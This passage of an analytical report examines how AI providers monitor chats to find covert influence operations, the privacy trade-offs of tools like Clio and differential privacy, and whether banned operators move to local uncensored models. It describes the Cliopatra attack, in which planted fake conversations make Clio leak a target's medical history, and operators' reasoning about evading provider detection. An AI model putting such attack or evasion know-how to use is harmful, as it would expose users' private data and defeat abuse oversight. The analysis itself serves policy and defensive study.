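The regulation also restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means when they have legal or similarly significant effects. A ban could have such an effect on someone whose work depends on the account. In 2023 a Dutch appeals court found that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts by automated decision, with little more than symbolic human involvement. Human review would be similarly symbolic if the reviewer approved whatever an AI agent recommended.

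Anthropic states in its July policy that it makes no decisions of this kind. Yet it banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and a person is very unlikely to have decided each case. The company may therefore be assuming that losing a Claude account is usually not significant enough for the rule to apply. Investigations of covert operations probably involve far more human judgement than mass bans.

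### Looking for patterns without reading chats

Providers can study how people use their models without having employees read individual conversations. The best-known method is Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in December 2024. It has four main steps:

1. **Extract features.** A model reads each conversation and notes its topic, the task and other features, leaving out names and private details. For a request to translate a rota, it might write "translating staff schedules from Chinese to Indonesian".
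2. **Group similar conversations.** A program converts these notes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then puts notes with similar numbers together.
3. **Summarise the groups.** A model writes a title and a short description for each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. **Remove identifying detail.** A model checks the descriptions and discards any that could still point to a particular person.

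An analyst then sees a map of topics, with large groups divided into smaller ones. To test Clio, Anthropic generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations in several languages, so that it knew the topics in advance. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe what large numbers of people are doing, but the test did not measure whether it could find somebody who was hiding their purpose.

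Anthropic has nevertheless used Clio to look for abuse, and found a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio also revealed mistakes by Anthropic's other filters, which had flagged job seekers asking for advice on their own CVs and had missed some harmful content when users asked for translations. Both mistakes matter in a search for administrative use, which often involves CVs and translations.

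To act on such a finding, the company has to trace the group back to individual accounts, which undoes some of the anonymity. Anthropic said that only a small number of authorised staff could see the results of these safety investigations. Clio therefore delays the point at which someone reads a user's chats and reduces the number of users affected, but someone still has to look at an identifiable account before banning it.

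Outside researchers have also found that Clio's privacy protection can fail. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai et al., 2026) tested an attack on a version of the system using artificial medical chats. The attacker wrote fake conversations resembling the target's, so that Clio would group them together and the group would be large enough to report. Clio's description of the group could then reveal what the target had written. An attacker who knew the target's basic demographic details and one symptom could extract the target's medical history in 39% of cases. The final privacy check often failed to detect the leak. The attacker needs to see Clio's output, so the risk is greatest when a company publishes detailed results.

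*Differential privacy* offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Let D and D′ be two collections of chats that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the program that turns a collection into a report. M is differentially private, with a privacy parameter ε, if the following holds for every set S of possible reports:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A small ε means that the report would look almost the same whether or not that person had used the chatbot. The program does this by adding random noise to its counts and groupings. Practical systems usually allow a tiny extra probability that the guarantee fails. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at Google built such a system, called Urania. It adds noise when grouping conversations, picks out keywords that enough of them share, and has a model write each description from the keywords alone. The guarantee holds even against an attacker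 who plants fake chats, but the descriptions lose some detail.

The same guarantee makes it impossible to find a lone operator reliably. Suppose ε is 1 and a report would mention fake political accounts one time in 1,000 if the operator had never used the service. With his chats included, it could mention them at most 2.7 times in 1,000. For ten accounts working together, the maximum increase is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer rules out detection, though the noise may still hide a group that small.

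Clio has a similar limit for a less mathematical reason. The "cyber special operations" reports came from one ChatGPT account, as did the articles in No Bell. If Clio put such an account's chats in a group of their own, it would drop the group as too small. More probably, it would put them in a huge group with a name like "editing work reports", where nobody would notice them. A provider could learn from these methods that many accounts were being used to translate messages for a romance scam, but not that one official was reporting on a campaign against the prime minister of Japan.

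### The case for looking, and the case against

Privacy is also a reason to investigate, since some operators publish dissidents' personal details or keep files on scam victims. If nobody at the provider may look at their accounts, the operators can violate their targets' privacy while keeping their own. Dissidents often can't turn to the police at home, and a harassed person may see only a series of hostile strangers, whereas OpenAI could show that much of the abuse had a common source.

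This argument is strongest when a provider has a specific reason to suspect an account. It is weaker for searching every account, because the benefit to a few victims must then outweigh a small intrusion on an enormous number of people.

Such a search may deter people from asking legitimate questions. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance became news. That was surveillance by a government, and a company that can only close an account is less frightening. But a journalist with a leaked Russian report, or an exile with a threatening message to translate, might reasonably decide not to give it to a monitored chatbot.

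If a provider keeps more chats for its investigators, courts can also order it to give more to people outside the investigation. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The general requirement ended that September, but the court later made the company give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

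Governments may want to use a provider's search agent for their own purposes. An agent that can recognise a regular report on posts written under false names could, given a different description, recognise the minutes of an illegal opposition party. A provider that has built one can still refuse an unlawful request, but it can no longer say that it lacks the means to comply. Governments have put similar pressure on Yahoo. In 2004 it gave the Chinese authorities account information that helped them convict Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a censorship order abroad and was sentenced to ten years in prison. In 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had also built software to scan its customers' incoming email for US intelligence.

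### Which safeguards would help?

The easiest safeguard is for the provider to write down a narrow purpose for the search and forbid other uses of the results. Current purposes are broad. "Misuse" can cover anything from an influence operation to a shared password, and Anthropic's flagged chats can go into model training. A provider could at least exempt chats that a reviewer has cleared from training, and delete them on the normal schedule. A narrow purpose would prevent a search for foreign operators from gradually expanding to cover everything, though it would not stop a determined government.

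Staged access limits how much anybody reads. An agent could first give a reviewer a summary without the user's name, then a few relevant passages, and open the whole account only if a second person agreed. Google already disconnects chats from users' accounts before it sends them to outside reviewers. Investigators eventually have to link accounts and check where the text appeared, but they could reject many innocent cases before learning who the user is. A short extract may leave out the innocent explanation, so the second person has to be able to ask for more context as well as less.

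Access logs discourage employees from opening chats they shouldn't. In June, Anthropic introduced rules for organisations that had previously had zero retention. Only a small set of approved reviewers can open flagged content, and Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The document setting out these rules doesn't include the same commitment for consumer accounts. A log shows only that somebody opened a chat, so an auditor also needs the reason they gave at the time to judge whether they should have.

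Notifying users that their chats have been read gives them a chance to object, but it is the hardest safeguard to reconcile with an investigation, since a warning would let operators delete evidence and open new accounts. OpenAI provides for notice only when it takes action against a user. A provider could notify people later, for example six months after a reviewer had read their chats and found nothing wrong. Some would be alarmed, but without such a notice, the people with the best reason to complain would never learn that their chats had been read.

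Outside audit is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't depend mainly on the company's word. Under the internal approvals that OpenAI's investigators described, the company judges itself. An independent auditor could compare the access log with the stated purpose of each search, read a sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed, and publish the number of referrals to each government. The auditor would have to read some private chats, so the sample should be small and the auditor should be bound by the same access rules as the staff. Counting referrals doesn't require reading any chats, and a provider could start publishing that number immediately.

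## Do bans and publicity stop operators, or move them to local models?

When OpenAI finds a covert operation, it bans the accounts, passes information to other companies and authorities, and often publishes a report. The operators may then give up, open new accounts or switch to a *local model*, which runs on their own machines so that no outside provider sees their requests. Operators can run models locally because some developers release *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and use. If many operators switched, providers would no longer see the paperwork from which they have learned the most about these operations.

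### What bans and refusals have achieved

OpenAI's clearest success was against an automated operation that it banned in 2024. The operators gave the model one invented personality after another and asked how each would reply to the same tweet, then posted the replies from what looked like hundreds of social media accounts. Nimmo said at OpenAI's June event that the ban had taken the whole operation offline for about ten weeks. That could cover the end of an election campaign, but an operation planned to last for years can wait that long. Nimmo didn't say how the operators resumed, and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the figure.

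The ban was effective because the operation could not produce its replies without the model. Banning people who use a chatbot for paperwork does much less damage. An official who loses access to ChatGPT has to polish his monthly report himself, but his colleagues keep posting, and OpenAI no longer receives the reports.

Refusing a request may not cause much delay either. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the operators were posting their memes and videos by 27 October. Social media companies probably hindered the campaign more, since the user reported that they removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. The refusal may have left the operators with a worse plan, but there is no way to tell.

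Some operators come back after a ban. OpenAI first banned "Storm-2035", a likely Iranian operation, in August 2024 and reported its return in June 2025. The users wrote prompts in Persian, usually asking for about a dozen tweets at a time in English or Spanish. They posted the tweets from accounts posing as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Some tweets supported Scottish independence or Irish reunification, while others defended the rights of Latinos in America or praised Iran's armed forces. A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes, and OpenAI rated the renewed operation 1 on the Breakout Scale, the lowest level.

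Storm-2035 looked smaller after the ban. In 2024 its operators had generated material for X, Instagram and several websites, but in 2025 OpenAI found their comments only on X. The ban may have shrunk the operation. However, OpenAI also thought the operators were trying harder to keep their different kinds of work separate, so they may have been doing the rest where OpenAI couldn't see it. They didn't fully succeed in separating the work, as one account that usually posted about Scotland in English tweeted about Gaza in Spanish, possibly by mistake.

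Comm&Sense, the Philippine marketing company behind "High Five", apparently tried several times to return after OpenAI banned its first accounts. The Russian operation "Stop News" returned within a year of OpenAI's first report on it. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), the group had by then also used other companies' AI tools to make YouTube videos. A ban by one provider doesn't affect work done with another's tools unless the two companies share what they know.

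### What sharing and publicity have achieved

According to Nimmo, OpenAI gave Meta a lead about a Cambodian scam centre and received new leads in return, and sharing that lead had a larger effect than OpenAI's own ban. Meta could remove the fake profiles that the scammers used to meet their victims. A scammer can sign up for another chatbot in minutes, but building a set of convincing profiles takes much longer.

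Meta gave OpenAI the lead on "No Bell", the Russian operation that planted articles in the African press. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account, and Meta banned the Facebook pages that had posted its material, the largest of which had about 3,000 followers. But the operation had more success with its articles on news sites, where OpenAI found 53 under the name of the apparently fictitious Dr Godsin. Only the sites' editors could remove those, and they would first have to learn of the problem, which is one reason to publish findings.

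Publicity has not stopped CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. In June 2024 the security company Recorded Future (2024) found that the network's operators had changed some of their web hosting and left fewer traces of AI in their articles, probably in response to earlier reports about them. At the end of that year, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that supports the network. CopyCop still created more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025).

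According to the report, John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had named him its "Disinformer of the Year" for 2024. In March 2025 CopyCop's operators registered a website called "News Guard Parody". Some operators evidently don't mind attention, and Dougan lives where American prosecutors can't easily reach him. Publicity might harm a contractor that wants respectable clients, or a think tank that needs real experts, more than it harms him.

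### The evidence that operators are using local models

CopyCop is also the best-documented case of an influence operation that runs its own models. The U.S. Treasury said the Moscow centre had built a server for its AI tools with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Recorded Future found a login page for a chat program, probably meant for self-hosted models, on a website linked to Dougan. Code visible in his interview with French television used Ollama, a program for running models locally. He had also told a meeting in Moscow about using an "uncensored" version of Llama, a model that Meta released for anyone to download.

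Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop was very likely using such models instead of a commercial service. It was less sure which ones, but suggested two uncensored versions of Llama 3, partly because they were popular. Another reason was that a published article included model output that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, although such output often gets the date wrong.

The Treasury wrote that the centre wanted to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block its work, and Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russia. There is no evidence in these sources that fear of a provider's investigators drove CopyCop to local models. An operator may therefore switch because a hosted model refuses his requests or because a company might cut him off, even if he has never considered who reads his chats. The evidence also concerns only fake news articles, and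 does not show that CopyCop's staff write their reports or do their accounts on the same server.

Using local models has had drawbacks. Removing a model's restrictions can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop published several articles that still contained the model's remarks to its user. One supposedly exclusive story about Ukraine ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Recorded Future thought local, uncensored models were probably holding the network back. But both of the models it suggested CopyCop might be using are small and derive from a 2024 release, so CopyCop's difficulties are weak evidence about what an operator could run at the end of 2026.

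The Chinese evidence relates more closely to office work but is less certain. In a monthly report, the "cyber special operations" user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in pictures and can't write. The teams may therefore have been as interested in monitoring images as in producing text. OpenAI could not confirm the user's claim. The user's other updates mentioned AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, content creation and "internal documentation", apparently mostly on local models. This is the most direct published sign that an operation's paperwork may be moving to local models, although the user was still using ChatGPT to edit paperwork.

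OpenAI's written report says only that the campaign against Takaichi appeared to go ahead without ChatGPT. The operators may have used a local model, another company's chatbot, or no AI at all for most of the work. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reported that the campaign had likely used locally hosted Chinese models and attributed this to OpenAI, but the claim is not in OpenAI's written report.

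Hackers have also shown interest in local models. In June 2025 OpenAI described users connected to two Chinese hacking groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, who asked ChatGPT for help setting up models such as DeepSeek on their own machines. Their requests let OpenAI see what they were preparing to do. OpenAI banned them but found no evidence that its models had given them any ability they could not have got elsewhere, so the ban probably did little to hinder them.

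### Are open-weight models good enough for office work?

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. The gap varies with the task.

A lag of a few months in open-weight models hardly matters for writing reports. The operators of "Sneer Review" used ChatGPT for a performance review in the first half of 2025, and today's best open-weight models are well ahead of anything ChatGPT offered then. The lag probably matters little for translation between widely spoken languages, too. It might matter more for a language with little training text, or for an operator who has to pass as an American through a long argument.

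Running a model is a bigger obstacle. The strongest open-weight models are very large, so running them requires expensive hardware and someone to maintain it. Smaller ones are less capable, but they run on an ordinary office computer and can tidy up a page of bureaucratic prose. For that kind of work, ChatGPT's main remaining advantage is that the user only has to open a web page.

An operator can also use an open-weight model hosted by another company, which is almost as convenient as ChatGPT and requires no hardware of his own. The host could see his requests, but OpenAI could not. A host in China would be unlikely to publish a report about the Chinese police, so for OpenAI's investigators the effect would be much the same as if he had switched to a local model.

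### The evidence that operators are staying

Some operators have kept using American chatbots even though they apparently had alternatives. The "cyber special operations" user wrote about local models but kept bringing the reports to ChatGPT. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that two Chinese operations had used American models to generate attacks on American technology policy, but it could not determine why. The operators may have wanted better colloquial English or better pictures, or they may have been used to ChatGPT.

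Press coverage doesn't seem to have deterred operators either. The press covered Chinese operators' performance reviews in June 2025 and the "cyber special operations" reports in February 2026. Yet in October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the Russians behind "Dark Clark", who had used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior.

However, OpenAI can only see the operators who stay. Suppose 100 operations once used ChatGPT for paperwork and 60 of them have moved to local models. OpenAI would go on finding cases among the remaining 40, and each new case would look like evidence that operators don't leave. A drop in reported cases might mean operators were moving, but it could also mean they were hiding better or that OpenAI was publishing less.

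Leaks are a better test because they don't depend on what a provider can see. The leaked invoices from Politology, the Russian network once tied to Prigozhin, included subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, so at least one network was still paying for American chatbots. With budgets from ten or twenty operations, researchers could compare spending on subscriptions with spending on servers, though the budgets wouldn't show employees' use of free accounts.

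### When is a hosted model worth the risk?

At OpenAI's June event, Nimmo said his team wanted to make "the inconvenience of getting caught higher than the convenience of using the model". This can be written as a simple inequality. Let B be what an organisation gains each month by using a hosted model instead of its next best option, p the chance that the provider catches it that month, and L what it would lose from exposure. The organisation should use the hosted model as long as:

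B > p × L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operation has 20 employees and ChatGPT saves each of them five more hours a month than a local model would. At 10 dollars an hour, B is 1,000 dollars. If exposure would cost the operation 100,000 dollars in lost accounts, websites and contracts, and the monthly chance of exposure is 2%, the expected loss is 2,000 dollars, so the operation should forbid ChatGPT. If the only consequence were a quiet ban costing 20,000 dollars, the expected loss would be 400 dollars, and the operation should keep using ChatGPT.

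B is only the advantage over the next best option, so it shrinks as open-weight models improve and become easier to run. If B in the example fell to 200 dollars, even the quiet ban would make the organisation leave. A provider could therefore lose sight of more operators each year even if its detection got no better. Operators act on their own estimate of p, which they have to base largely on what providers publish.

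But the employee often makes the decision, and he has less to lose than the organisation. Suppose each of the 20 employees adds a tenth of a percentage point to the monthly chance of exposure. One employee's use of ChatGPT then costs the organisation 100 dollars a month in expected losses and saves him 50 dollars' worth of time. If exposure would cost him personally 1,000 dollars, perhaps in a lost bonus, his own expected loss is one dollar a month. He will keep using ChatGPT even though the organisation would be better off if he stopped.

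His boss can change this by catching and punishing him. If the boss catches an offender in one month out of 20, the penalty would have to be more than 980 dollars, or about two and a half weeks' pay. Shapiro described this problem of a leader who can't watch his subordinates work. A strict police bureau could probably handle this problem more easily than a contractor with freelancers in three countries. A police employee may also fear something much worse than a lost bonus, in which case he needs less watching.

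The "cyber special operations" user may be such an employee, since the province supposedly had its own models and the user went to ChatGPT anyway. But the user's superiors may have known and approved. OpenAI has published nothing that shows which is true.

### Ban at once, keep watching, or publish?

A provider that finds an operator must decide how soon to act and how much to tell the public. It could, for example, watch the accounts for two weeks, then ban them, and publish a report a month later.

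An immediate ban makes most sense when the operator is using the model directly to cause harm. OpenAI thought "Date Bait", a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, so a month spent collecting evidence could have meant hundreds more victims. A quick ban also limits how much private material investigators read. But investigators may miss other accounts in the cluster, and the operator learns he has been detected before they have worked out whom he reports to.

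The case for waiting to ban an account is stronger when it is used only for paperwork, because a ban would stop little and the next report may reveal more than the last. If OpenAI had banned the "cyber special operations" user on the day ChatGPT refused to plan the Takaichi campaign, it would not have received the status report that contained the hashtag. OpenAI hasn't said whether it was already watching the account or found it later, so it may have obtained that report by luck.

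A provider that watches an operator instead of banning it knowingly goes on helping it. The provider's model would still be polishing reports about the harassment of dissidents, and a dissident who found out might reasonably ask why nobody had warned him. Investigators would also read more about victims and other third parties. Watching longer may clear an innocent suspect, but it also intrudes further on his privacy. A provider that chooses to watch should therefore set a deadline, have somebody outside the investigation approve any extension, and stop at once if a person is in danger.

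Publishing the details of an operation allows people who would otherwise never hear of it to act. After OpenAI described the International Burke Institute, reporters called its supposed experts and found that several had no connection with the institute. Editors can search their archives for fake authors, and employees of a fake think tank can find out who they work for. Publicity also increases what operators stand to lose (L in the inequality).

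Publicity also warns other operators. The Burke Institute corrected one of the false bylines on its website after OpenAI pointed it out, so somebody there was probably following the coverage. Users in a Chinese operation called "Uncle Spam" asked ChatGPT for the best times to post, and OpenAI suggested that this might be a reaction to a 2022 report in which Meta had noted their Chinese working hours. This example is weak, because any marketing agency might ask the same question. The Axios article on the Takaichi campaign ended with the question of whether operators would change their tactics now that OpenAI had made them public.

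Detailed publication could help organisations to enforce a rule against pasting reports into chatbots, which would hide them from providers. Many bosses may not know that their staff do this, and they can learn it from a provider's publications. Employees who read that others got caught may still decide that the risk is worth taking, but a boss who reads it has a reason to start checking. Publication could also endanger the employee, because his superiors might recognise his report from a description, and a Chinese police employee could face severe punishment for leaking it.

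A provider can reduce these drawbacks by privately giving account names and technical details to other companies, as OpenAI did with Meta, so that they can act before the operators read the public report. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also passed information on both of its October 2026 cases to the relevant authorities. The provider can then leave out of its public report how investigators found the operation, but the more it leaves out, the harder it is for outsiders to check its conclusions.

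### What stays visible after a move

An operator who moves to a local model hides his requests, but he still has to put his material where people will see it. CopyCop's operators registered 35 websites aimed at Americans on a single day in January 2025. Recorded Future didn't need to see what anyone had typed into a model to find that almost certainly all of these sites were on the same server, or that the operators had used at least 43 throwaway email addresses to register French sites.

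Social media companies can still see who runs an account, when it posts and how it pays for advertisements. Even OpenAI can sometimes find accounts that don't use its models. It used behaviour on X to identify the accounts that spread false claims there about leaked ChatGPT data, but it noticed their connection to "Tech and Tariffs" only because it already knew about the ChatGPT users in that operation.

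The paperwork doesn't disappear either. The employee still sends his report to a superior, and copies stay on the organisation's computers, where a disgruntled colleague can take them or a prosecutor may obtain them. The public learned about the GRU's support for CopyCop from The Washington Post and the US Treasury, without help from a chatbot provider. But a leak may come years late or never. In the Takaichi case, by contrast, OpenAI's investigators were following the operators' hashtags by November 2025, about a month after the campaign began.
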